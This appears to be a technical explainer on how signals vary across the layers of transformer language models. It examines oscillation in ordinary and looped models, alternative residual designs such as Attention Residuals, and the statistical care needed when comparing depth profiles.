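A spectrum shows how strongly waves of different periods contribute to a profile. It can detect slow oscillations, which produce few sign changes, but it separates similar periods very poorly when there are few layers. In a 32-layer model, the waves that fit a whole number of times have periods of 32, 16, 10.7, 8, 6.4 and so on down to 2 layers, so a cycle of 12 layers is hard to tell from one of 14. With 80 layers, the available periods around 12 and 14 are 16, 13.3 and 11.4.

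Noise also produces peaks in a spectrum. If the layers' contributions are independent and normally distributed, the strongest of the 15 waves with periods from 32 down to just over 2 layers has on average 3.3 times the mean power. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces measurement error, but the spectrum still comes from only 32 layers, which may differ from one another irregularly.

### Writing and erasing in ordinary models

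The best candidate for oscillation in ordinary models is the opposition that Patrawala and colleagues measured between the updates of neighbouring layers. When they paired neighbouring layers' updates from different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The usual cosine of −0.2 is about six standard deviations from that average, too far to be chance. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5 per cent of training, had appeared by 21 per cent and then grew stronger.

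The second layer responds directly to the first. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the first layer's update in the second layer's input, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the second layer's output often pointed the same way as the missing update, especially in earlier layers.

Whether this amounts to oscillation depends on what the third layer does. Suppose each layer writes some lasting content p(l) and some temporary content t(l), and erases the temporary content of the layer before:

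u(l) = p(l) + t(l) − t(l−1)

If all these parts are unrelated, the cosine between neighbouring updates is

−‖t‖² / ( ‖p‖² + 2‖t‖² )

The cosine between adjacent updates is −0.2 when a fifth of an update's squared length comes from new temporary content, a fifth from erasure, and three fifths from lasting content. Updates two layers apart then have a cosine of zero. This model contains a chain of local signals that each last one layer, and no signal in it oscillates.

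If layers oscillated, the third layer would restore what the second had erased, so updates two layers apart would tend to be positively correlated. Patrawala and colleagues found that updates of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively correlated. This fits a chain of local signals, but an average over whole updates could hide oscillation along a few directions.

Their Jacobian measurements also suggest erasure. They took the fifty strongest directions in the first layer's update, which together accounted for at least 15 per cent of its variance, and calculated how the second layer would respond to a small change along each. Where the two layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. If the response along a direction is λ, a change of size 1 becomes 1 + λ after the layer. A response of −1 therefore erases the change, while a response of −1.8 would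 reverse it, leaving −0.8. So the cluster at −1 indicates content that the second layer erases, and the cluster at 0.5 indicates content that it strengthens.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to keep only "million". They did not test this explanation directly.

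Massive activations are a well-documented case of a fixed signal that one or two early sublayers write and one or a few late ones cancel. The signal rises and falls only once, so it is local, although it lasts for most of the model. In an oscillation, further components would have to write the same values again and cancel them again. Csordás and colleagues found negative cosines between each layer's update and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, but these don't show oscillation either, because each layer may be opposing different content.

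### Ripples from the architecture

Some models repeat a fixed pattern of layer types, which could cause a regular oscillation in a depth profile. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 models have five local-attention layers for every global-attention layer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in the 4B version, the global layers are 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, and a local layer can look back only 1,024 tokens.

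If a signal depends on a fact 10,000 tokens back and only the global layers add to it, the layers' contributions repeat the pattern 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. A spectrum of these contributions would peak at a period of six layers, but the signal itself would rise in steps and never reverse. It would oscillate only if the local layers removed part of what the global layers had added.

Testing short prompts would help identify the cause. On a text of fewer than 1,024 tokens, both kinds of layer can attend to the same tokens, so a ripple that appears only on longer texts probably comes from the attention window. A ripple on short texts could come from other differences, since the global layers also encode token positions differently and have their own trained weights.

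Existing measurements of Gemma provide little evidence for or against such an oscillation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the average length of the residual stream in a 46-layer Gemma model grew almost without interruption, from about 940 to 42,900, or roughly 9 per cent per layer. The study did not test for oscillation, and growth that alternated between 2 and 16 per cent would also make the length rise at every layer.

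Alternating attention and feed-forward sublayers can have a similar effect. Suppose a signal starts at 0, and in each layer attention adds 3 and the feed-forward sublayer then subtracts 2. Measured after every sublayer, the signal oscillates (3, 1, 4, 2, 5, 3), but measured only at the end of each layer, it rises steadily (1, 2, 3).

Patrawala and colleagues' sublayer measurements fit such a zigzag. Feed-forward outputs tend to have negative cosines with both the attention output just before them and the next layer's feed-forward output, while attention outputs tend to have positive cosines with one another. But these cosines compare whole outputs, so they don't show that any particular signal zigzags.

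In Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters, the size of the updates may oscillate across depth. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) describes the model, which has 16 ordinary layers, then runs one block of layers four times and a second block four times. Relative to the residual stream, the first block's updates have sizes of 0.26, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.33, and the second block's have sizes of 0.29, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.41. Both sequences peak at the third repetition, but two peaks are too few to establish a period, and an oscillation in update size doesn't mean that any signal reverses.

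### A true cycle in one dimension

Looped models apply the same map again and again, so whatever reverses a signal once can reverse it again at the next step. A state that the map leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Let s be the distance from a fixed point along one direction, and suppose that each step multiplies it by a constant:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
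| Multiply by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Multiply by −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.41 | −0.33 |

If each step multiplies a state's displacement from a fixed point by 0.8, the state approaches the point smoothly, while a factor of −0.8 makes it alternate from one side to the other as it approaches. In both cases, the remaining distance is less than 1 per cent of the starting distance after 21 steps. A factor of −1 would make the state alternate permanently between two values, and a factor of −1.1 would make the alternation grow. In two or more dimensions, the state can also spiral around the fixed point.

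The alternating state moves nine times as far at each step (1.8 instead of 0.2 at the start), so a model that stops when its steps become small runs longer and ends closer to the fixed point. With a threshold of 0.01, the smooth version stops after 15 steps at a distance of 0.035, while the alternating version stops after 25 steps at a distance of 0.004.

Developers often want looped models to reach a stable fixed point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that does can run for more steps than usual without oscillating or diverging.

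### Fixed points, orbits and drifts

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after. During training, the number of repetitions varied around an average of 32. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues reported that the model's hidden states did not always settle as the core repeated. Some followed orbits, and others, which the researchers called sliders, drifted steadily in one direction.

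*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined the states after individual layers inside the repeated block. On a mathematics prompt where the state after the whole block followed an orbit, these states did too. It then classified how the states behaved at each token of the GSM8K test questions. Orbits and drifts did not occur at the same token, but each often occurred at tokens where another layer's state had reached a fixed point.

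That combination is surprising because, once one layer's state at a token stops changing, the next layer's state can keep moving only if it receives changing information from other tokens. If it doesn't receive any, the classification must have counted slow movement as a fixed point. According to the study, its method may have misclassified some orbits as "unknown". The study's conditional probabilities don't show how common orbits are overall.

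*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that Huginn's states tend to approach fixed points over more repetitions. In the paper, a token counts as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent per repetition. Later tokens sometimes reach this threshold before earlier ones. However, meeting the threshold does not rule out drift, because a state that kept growing by 1.9 per cent per repetition in the same direction would more than double in length over 50 repetitions.

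Dau and colleagues found that Huginn's relative update size fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 repetitions, or by about 12 per cent per repetition. Its prediction loss improved by only 0.0018 between repetitions 16 and 32, so the later updates have little effect on its predictions on average, though they could still matter for individual tokens. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) also observed that a trained looped model can give a useful answer without having reached a fixed point.

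### Does the motion do useful work?

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this on two small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM, 7 million parameters) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 27 million). Neither is a language model. For each puzzle, Park and Rusch located a fixed point that gave the correct solution, computed the Jacobian there and examined the slowest-fading component of the motion.

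In FPRM, this component turned by a median of 179.7 degrees per step, almost exactly the alternation in the example above. In HRM, the median was 3.9 degrees, so a full turn would take about 92 steps. Since HRM typically came close to its solution after 43 steps, many of its spirals probably never completed a turn. These figures don't show how common oscillation is, because Park and Rusch kept only the fixed points where the slowest component was oscillatory.

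A slow oscillation can also delay other components. Let u be the oscillating component and e another one that depends on it:

u(t+1) = −0.9·u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + u(t)

Without u, e would fall below 1 per cent of its starting value in 7 steps, but with u it eventually shrinks only as fast as u does, by 10 per cent per step. Park and Rusch proved this in general, then tested it by removing the slow oscillating component once, near the solution, and letting the model continue normally. The model settled on the same solution sooner, after 162 layer evaluations instead of 218 in FPRM and 672 instead of 768 in HRM.

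Before FPRM had settled on an answer, Park and Rusch estimated the direction of the alternation and halved the model's movement along it at every later step, which reduced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of movement along another direction reduced accuracy by 1.1 points, and suppressing the alternation after the answer had stabilized had no effect. They conclude that oscillation can contribute to the computation early on.

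The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of 5.9 points is 0.6 to 13.1, which overlaps the interval for the other direction (0.0 to 2.8). The intervention also halved all movement along the chosen direction, including any steady progress towards the solution. A better test of whether the back-and-forth motion itself is useful would be to average each pair of successive steps, which would remove most of the alternation and keep the steady part.

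Park and Rusch also built a model whose state at each token can rotate without affecting the answer or the test for when to stop. It solved 97.9 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles and typically stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. But the model also carries momentum from one step to the next, and without momentum its accuracy fell to 87.8 per cent. Its success therefore doesn't show that the oscillation in FPRM was unnecessary.

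### How looped and ordinary models pass on noise

Dau and colleagues compared how looped and ordinary models respond to random noise. They added noise with a tenth of the hidden state's norm and measured the factor by which the disturbance grew or shrank at later steps. The last column of the table shows what the total change would be if these factors applied at every step.

| Model | Type | Factor per step | Steps | Compounded factor |
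|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary | 1.011 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 1.060 | 28 | 5.1 |
| Sona | Looped | 1.067 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Huginn | Looped | 0.892 | 32 | 0.03 |

Only Huginn damps the noise. It was trained with a varying number of repetitions, but that does not seem to be the reason. After 1,000 further training steps, Sona's factor was 1.053 with varying depth and 1.069 with fixed depth.

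Dau and colleagues also write that Qwen3-1.7B amplifies disturbances more than 80-fold over its 28 layers. That would require an average factor of about 1.17 per layer, but they report 1.06. If 1.06 is the mean of the layers' factors for a given text, total growth on that text cannot exceed 5.1-fold. If it is the median, total growth could be higher. For example, 27 layers with a factor of 1.06 and one with a factor of 16.6 would give 80-fold growth. A few texts with exceptional growth could also raise the average total. Dau and colleagues do not say how they averaged either figure, so the 80-fold increase is not reliable evidence of how strongly the model amplifies disturbances.

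None of these factors can reveal an oscillation, because they measure only the length of the disturbance, and multiplying it by 0.8 or by −0.8 changes its length by the same factor. The directions of successive updates are more informative. In Sona, the cosine between the first update and later ones fell from 0.55 to 0.06 by the fourth repetition. If the block were pushing the state back and forth along one line, the cosine would have alternated between negative and positive values.

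## Training models that combine layers differently

An ordinary pre-norm model adds every update to the residual stream with a weight of 1. To find out what this rule does, researchers train models that combine their layers in other ways and compare the losses. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

### Dilution

The usual complaint about the plain sum is dilution, meaning that an update of fixed size turns the stream less as the stream gets longer. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The stream then has length √l when it reaches layer l, and the layer turns it by arctan(1/√l), which is 45 degrees at layer 1, 14 degrees at layer 16 and 7 degrees at layer 64. Layer 64 would have to write an update of length 8 to turn the stream by 45 degrees.

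In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese AI company Moonshot argues that dilution forces later layers to write increasingly large outputs and obscures what early layers wrote.

Despite dilution, late layers in this example contribute as much to the final hidden state as early ones. After all 64 layers, each update makes up 1/65 of the stream's squared length. Layer 1 turned the stream much further than layer 64 did, but later layers then diluted its update. The main advantage of an early layer is that more layers can read what it wrote.

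### Changing the size of updates

Layer-Norm Scaling, a 2025 method, divides the normalised input to each sublayer in layer l by √l. If a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the updates in the example have length 1/√l, and after 64 layers the stream has length 2.4 instead of 8.1. Layer 64 now turns the stream by only 3 degrees, so in this idealised case the method limits the stream's growth but makes dilution worse. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as more stable training.

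Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that Layer-Norm Scaling raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tasks from 48.0 to 50.9 per cent. In narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, however, the loss with this method got worse beyond 96 layers.

Their own method multiplies what each sublayer reads and what it writes by factors that depend on the layer number:

factor = e^a · l^b

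The model learns separate values of a and b for reading and writing, and the method also rotates the normalisation weights with depth. Setting a to 0 and b to −1/2 for reading, and both to 0 for writing, would give Layer-Norm Scaling. The trained models reduced what sublayers read and amplified what they wrote, so the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times as large as in the ordinary model. They still had the lowest loss at every size, and matched the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute.

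Growth of the stream therefore causes dilution only if the updates grow more slowly than the stream. If every update were half as long as the current stream and at right angles to it, the stream would grow more than a thousandfold over 64 layers, but each layer would still turn it by 27 degrees.

Figliolia and Millidge remove the dependence on length altogether. Their norm-agnostic residual network (NAG) stores the stream's direction and its length separately. Each sublayer reads only the direction d, a vector of standard length. The network removes the part of the sublayer's output that points along d, rescales the rest to standard length to give n, and computes

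new d = (d + g·n) / √(1 + g²)

The network learns the gain g and adjusts it for each token. This gain sets the angle of the turn, whose tangent is g. The stored length is multiplied by √(1 + g²), but this length matters only at the end, where a longer stream makes the predictions more confident.

They compared NAG with ordinary models at depths of 18 to 40 layers, all with about 900 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens. NAG had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage grew substantially with depth. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it scored 0.9 points higher at 18 layers and 1.9 points higher at 40. The sum of the turns over all layers grew roughly in proportion to depth with NAG and more slowly without it.

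These results fit the dilution account, but NAG makes two other changes, either of which could lower the loss by itself. It removes the part of each output that is parallel to the stream, and it adds a gate that depends on the token. The gain also worked best when it started at 1/√l, which gives the same shrinking turns as the plain sum in the example above. Training can change the gain afterwards, but starting with shrinking turns evidently did no harm.

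### Parallel streams

Hyper-connections give each token several residual streams. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the streams as the columns of a table X. In slightly simplified notation, a sublayer F does the following:

output = F( Norm( X·p ) )

new X = X·M + output·qᵀ

The weights p combine the streams into one input, M mixes the streams with one another, and q determines how much of the output goes to each stream. The model computes all three from the current X. With a single stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the plain sum.

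With two streams, layers could write mostly to one and leave early content undiluted in the other for a much later layer to read. But M acts at every sublayer, so its effects multiply and a signal could grow or vanish. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) therefore make M approximately doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so it cannot amplify the streams.

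The constraint can also make the streams more alike. If M keeps 90 per cent of each of two streams and takes 10 per cent from the other, it reduces the difference between them by a fifth at each sublayer. After ten sublayers, 11 per cent of the original difference is left. To keep early content separate across many sublayers, the model has to learn mixing matrices close to the identity.

### Attention over depth

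Attention Residuals (AttnRes) replace the running sum. Let v(0) be the embedding and v(i) the output of sublayer i, counting attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. Sublayer l receives a weighted average of everything before it:

x(l) = α(0→l)·v(0) + α(1→l)·v(1) + … + α(l−1→l)·v(l−1)

α(i→l) = exp( w(l)·RMSNorm(v(i)) ) / Σ_j exp( w(l)·RMSNorm(v(j)) )

The pseudo-query w(l) is a learned vector that is the same for every text. Its product with a normalised earlier output is that output's score, and the second formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights still vary from token to token because the outputs do.

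The table works through an invented model with three sublayers. The last row is the average that the model uses for its prediction.

| Reader | Scores for v(0), v(1), … | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sublayer 2 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Sublayer 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| Final prediction | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.20, 0.53 |

The input to sublayer 3 is mostly the embedding and includes very little of sublayer 1's output, but the final prediction depends more on that output again. In such a model, a signal can disappear from one sublayer's input and return in a later one without any sublayer erasing or rewriting it. A depth profile of these inputs can therefore appear to oscillate for a reason that does not exist in ordinary models.

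The Kimi Team sets all pseudo-queries to zero at the start of training, which makes all the weights equal. An equal average differs from the plain sum only in scale, and each sublayer normalises its input, so the model starts out equivalent to an ordinary transformer and departs from the plain sum only as training changes the pseudo-queries.

Large models use Block AttnRes, a version of AttnRes that needs fewer computing resources. It adds up the outputs within blocks of several sublayers, and later sublayers use attention to weight the block totals.

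### What the comparisons found

The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes and fitted curves of loss against compute. At the largest budget, the fitted loss was 1.692 for Block AttnRes and 1.714 for plain addition, which would need 1.25 times as much compute to match Block AttnRes. The team had tuned the training settings for plain addition, so the comparison may understate the gain. At the largest model size, a simplified version of mHC had a measured loss of 1.694, against 1.693 for Block AttnRes, so the gain doesn't depend on using attention to combine layers.

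The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Attention Residuals*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, notes that this was a separate experiment with two models trained from scratch, and that the Kimi Linear model Moonshot released uses ordinary addition. Block AttnRes scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

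| Benchmark | Plain addition | Block AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The Kimi Team links the large gains on GPQA-Diamond and Math to the several steps these tasks require. The evidence for this is thin. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 7.5-point gain is about 15 questions, and the team trained only one model of each kind. GSM8K also requires several steps, but Block AttnRes removed only 4 per cent of the errors there, compared with 6 per cent on TriviaQA.

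Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) provides independent support in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. The team tested Block AttnRes on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that it lowered loss by about 0.017. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gives the correct token about 1.7 per cent more probability on (geometric) average. Scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on GSM8K. These gains matter because the team found that loss on held-out training documents poorly predicted how models ranked on benchmarks. The team used Block AttnRes in its final 80-billion-parameter model.

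Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, instead found that AttnRes did worse than plain addition. In their 7.6-billion-parameter model, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 18.58 with AttnRes and 17.43 with plain addition. They also measured the weights in a smaller model, with about 500 million parameters and 28 layers. Even the largest weight in its deep layers was only about 0.2, so there was little selection among sources.

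The result from Luo and colleagues is weak evidence against the Kimi design, because they tested their own version of it. They describe this version as reading the running sums h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, instead of the separate outputs v(0), v(1), v(2). The sums overlap heavily, so an equal average of the first three is v(0) + ⅔·v(1) + ⅓·v(2), which gives earlier outputs more weight. This version therefore doesn't start out equivalent to plain addition. When Luo and colleagues let layers read separate changes and added the result to the ordinary stream, the larger model's perplexity fell to 16.00. All three versions of that model were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the Kimi Team used.

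González-Martínez and colleagues also kept the ordinary stream, but added a separate memory of earlier outputs that each sublayer can query. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than plain addition, mHC and AttnRes, so a model can benefit from reading earlier outputs selectively while keeping the plain sum.

### Which outputs do layers choose to read?

The Kimi Team plotted the average weights in a 16-layer model. Each sublayer gives most weight to the output just before it, and a few also give noticeable weight to outputs from much further back. The embedding keeps some weight at every depth, especially in the inputs to attention sublayers. Feed-forward sublayers concentrate more on recent outputs.

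These weights don't directly measure how much information comes from each source. The formula normalises the outputs before scoring them but not before averaging them, so an output of length 10 with a weight of 0.05 and an output of length 1 with a weight of 0.5 both contribute a vector of length 0.5. A recent output may also contain older information that its sublayer copied forward.

Restricting what sublayers can read gives better evidence. The Kimi Team trained these versions of the 16-layer model:

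| What each sublayer receives | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of all earlier outputs | 1.766 |
| Weighted average of the embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| All outputs, with learned weights that are the same for every text | 1.749 |
| All outputs, with weights that depend on the token | 1.737 |

Restricting AttnRes to a window of eight outputs, which covers four layers, removes nearly all of its benefit. Layers therefore use outputs from more than four layers back, which in an ordinary model would have to persist in the stream. The Kimi Team concludes more specifically that selective access to distant layers matters. That doesn't quite follow, because the window removes distant outputs that plain addition keeps. The windowed version could perform about as well as plain addition because it gains from choosing among recent outputs but loses from missing older ones.

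In the team's model, fixed weights, which are the same for every text, brought 0.017 of the total improvement of 0.029, or more than half. The team still stresses that the weights must depend on the token, because DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed weights, did no better than plain addition.

### A lower loss does not show that ordinary models fail

The experiments support the conclusion that better mixing lowers loss. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary models fail to integrate information across depth.

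The plain sum gives every earlier layer's output equal weight, but a later layer can still select content from it. If layer 5 writes a fact along a direction that other layers don't write to, layer 40 can read that direction through its own weights. The Kimi Team's statement that the sum allows "no selective access" to earlier layers is therefore true only of whole outputs. Selecting content becomes difficult when several layers write along overlapping directions, or when the fact is too weak after normalisation.

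Better mixing could also lower the loss by making training easier. In the 48-billion-parameter model with plain addition, gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) were much larger in the earliest layers than elsewhere. With Block AttnRes, they were more uniform across layers. The layers may therefore have learned better, even if access to earlier outputs matters little in the finished model.

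Some evidence suggests that the plain sum limits what extra layers can contribute. The Kimi Team compared 25 model shapes at the same compute and number of active parameters. Plain addition worked best when the stream's width was about 60 times the number of layers, and AttnRes when it was about 45 times. If the number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth, the best AttnRes model is about a fifth deeper than the best plain-addition model. NAG's growing advantage in deeper models is also evidence of this limit. But easier training could explain both results. A more direct test would be to train a matched pair of models and check whether the one with better mixing can combine, in a single pass, facts that the other can recall but cannot combine.

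### What do additional layers contribute?

Liu and colleagues approached the same question by asking how fast loss falls as models get deeper. They used published results for the Chinchilla models and fitted

loss = A/d^α + B/L^β + C/T^γ + E

where d is the width of the stream, L is the number of layers, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data. After they left out the 40 points with the highest loss, 203 remained. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. If the depth exponent is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

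The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4 per cent, but it assumes that width and depth contribute separately. In the Chinchilla family, deeper models are usually wider too, so the effects of width and depth are hard to tell apart. It is also unclear how uncertain the depth exponent is. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, they got an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fifteenth of the standard error in the main fit.

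They then worked out which exponent to expect if layers average out errors and which if they follow a smooth path in small steps:

- **Averaging.** Each layer supplies 1/L of the required change, with an error also proportional to 1/L. If the errors are independent, they add up to √L · 1/L = 1/√L. Near the optimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L.
- **Smooth refinement.** Each step deviates from the path by about 1/L². Independent deviations add up to √L · 1/L², and the loss falls as 1/L³.

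A small experiment tested these predictions. A "teacher" network with 128 layers and random weights turned random vectors into probability distributions, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate it. The teacher's layers moved each vector along a smooth path if they all had the same weights, and along a jagged path if each had its own.

With a jagged teacher, the exponent was close to 1, and the students' updates were small, even and nearly at right angles to one another, as in language models. With a smooth teacher, the exponent rose towards 3 during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models mostly average.

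However, students of a smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 before they finished training. This phase lasted longest when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, as a language model often does for the next token. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they were interested in models whose training has converged. But the Chinchilla project aimed to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, which usually means stopping while the loss is still falling. An exponent of about 1 is therefore compatible with smooth refinement in models that haven't finished training, so the main evidence for averaging is the angles between updates.

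The toy networks also have no attention. Liu and colleagues expect depth to have the same effect with attention, but did not test this. Each student processes a single vector, so no layer ever has to fetch information from another token before the next layer can use it. The students were also much shallower than the teacher, so they could not have copied its 128 different steps one by one. Averaging may have been the best solution available, whereas a language model might have enough layers for the steps its task requires.

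A patching experiment by Liu and colleagues on Pythia-12B suggests that groups of layers do different jobs. They corrupted the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring states in two groups of layers helped recover the answer "Seattle". The earlier group combined the tokens of the name, and the later group produced the city at the word "downtown".

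The AttnRes results are also evidence against averaging across the whole model. Equal weights would be the best choice if all layers made equally good, independent estimates of the same change. AttnRes starts with equal weights, but training moved them away from equality and the loss fell, so the outputs of different layers are not interchangeable in these models.

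## How to compare depth profiles across conditions

Many claims about depth require comparing two profiles. Researchers may want to know whether hard questions engage later layers than easy ones, or whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) mainly changes the upper half of a model. Two measured profiles always differ somewhere, so before researchers interpret a difference, they have to rule out the prompts, the way they plotted the signal, and chance as explanations.

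### Position and depth

Most studies measure at the last token of the prompt, although a signal there may come from an earlier token. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared a word's own tokens with the end of the prompt in 16 models. They trained probes to identify properties of the word, such as its last letter, at the word's tokens in a sentence that contains no question, at the end of that sentence, and at the end of a question about the property.

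At the end of the question, the probe's score has a bump about a tenth of the way through the layers, which is similar in models of every size. The score rises again past the halfway point, much more strongly in larger models. At the word's own tokens, the score does not grow reliably with model size. The late growth therefore depends on the question, and measuring only at the word would have missed it.

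Even these positions are not perfectly matched, because the question ends right after the word while the neutral sentence ends several tokens later. This could raise the question's score in early layers. Acharya and colleagues point out that these distances are the same in every model, so they cannot explain a difference between small and large models.

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers, so researchers can plot both against layer number. For models of different depths, relative depth is usually the better axis. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) listed, for each of 2,048 texts at each layer, the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states. Across 24 models, these lists agreed best between layers at similar relative depths. Csordás and colleagues found the same when they trained linear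 maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Layers at the same relative depth in different models correspond only approximately. In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agree on seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours, although these layers are 31 and 48 per cent of the way through their models. Two models whose profiles peak ten percentage points apart may therefore be doing the same thing.

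The number of measured layers also limits precision. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers per model, so they could locate a change only to within about 8 per cent of depth. In the 16-layer model that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the settings for 75 and 80 per cent of depth both fell on layer 12. For questions about sequential steps, the absolute layer number is still the right axis, because dependent steps need separate layers however deep the model is.

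### Length and direction

Because the residual stream grows with depth, a constant relative difference between conditions can look like accumulation. For example, if the stream's length doubles every eight layers, and its projection on some direction is always 0.3 times that length for easy questions and 0.4 times for hard ones, the gap between the two projections also doubles every eight layers.

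| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Raw signal, easy questions | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Raw signal, hard questions | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Raw difference | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Difference divided by length | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The raw difference grows eightfold because the layers keep writing along this direction, but the residual stream as a whole grows by the same factor, so after normalisation each layer receives the same difference. Dividing by the residual stream's length can also mislead, because a difference that one layer writes and the rest carry unchanged then seems to fade. Plotting both the raw and the divided difference distinguishes these two cases.

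The length of hidden states matters less for probes retrained at every layer, because these can adjust to the average growth in length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained syntax probes on raw and on normalised hidden states. The best probe recovered 77.6 per cent of the grammatical links between words from raw states and 77.4 per cent from normalised states, at neighbouring depths. The two profiles differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest layers, where the raw hidden states grow sharply in length.

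A related problem is that a shortened model's predictions may be too confident or not confident enough. Dau and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logits by a temperature that they fit separately at each depth. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best temperature was 1.03 for the full model but rose to 1.91 when they cut off layers. Poor calibration accounted for 16.5 per cent of the apparent loss in quality.

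Researchers also have to decide whether to use one probe direction for all layers or fit a separate one at each layer. If a direction from a base model stops working after fine-tuning, refitting it helps show whether the model lost the information or just encodes it differently.

Refitting can also create a difference from pure noise. For example, 50 easy and 50 hard prompts might produce hidden states with 4,096 entries, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and no true difference between the groups. Along a direction chosen in advance, the two averages typically differ by about 0.2. Along the line that connects the averages, they differ by about 12.8, and the same happens at every layer. Scoring new prompts removes this false difference, because the fitted direction is independent of their noise.

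### Many tests on correlated layers

Comparing two conditions at 32 layers takes 32 tests. At the 5 per cent level, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Tests at neighbouring layers are correlated, since the hidden state at layer 15 contains most of what was in the state at layer 14. Correlation lowers the probability of getting at least one false positive, but the false positives that do occur tend to be in adjacent layers. If the test statistics are normally distributed and neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, a layer next to a false positive has about a 60 per cent chance of being one too. A chance difference can therefore produce a "band" from layer 12 to layer 17, which looks far more convincing than a single layer but provides little more evidence.

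Treating related measurements as independent makes false positives even more likely. Ten thousand tokens from 20 texts are closer to 20 independent observations than to 10,000. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) counts each random seed as one observation. It also groups the layers into five depth bins for some tests, which leaves fewer tests to correct for but could hide an effect confined to a few layers.

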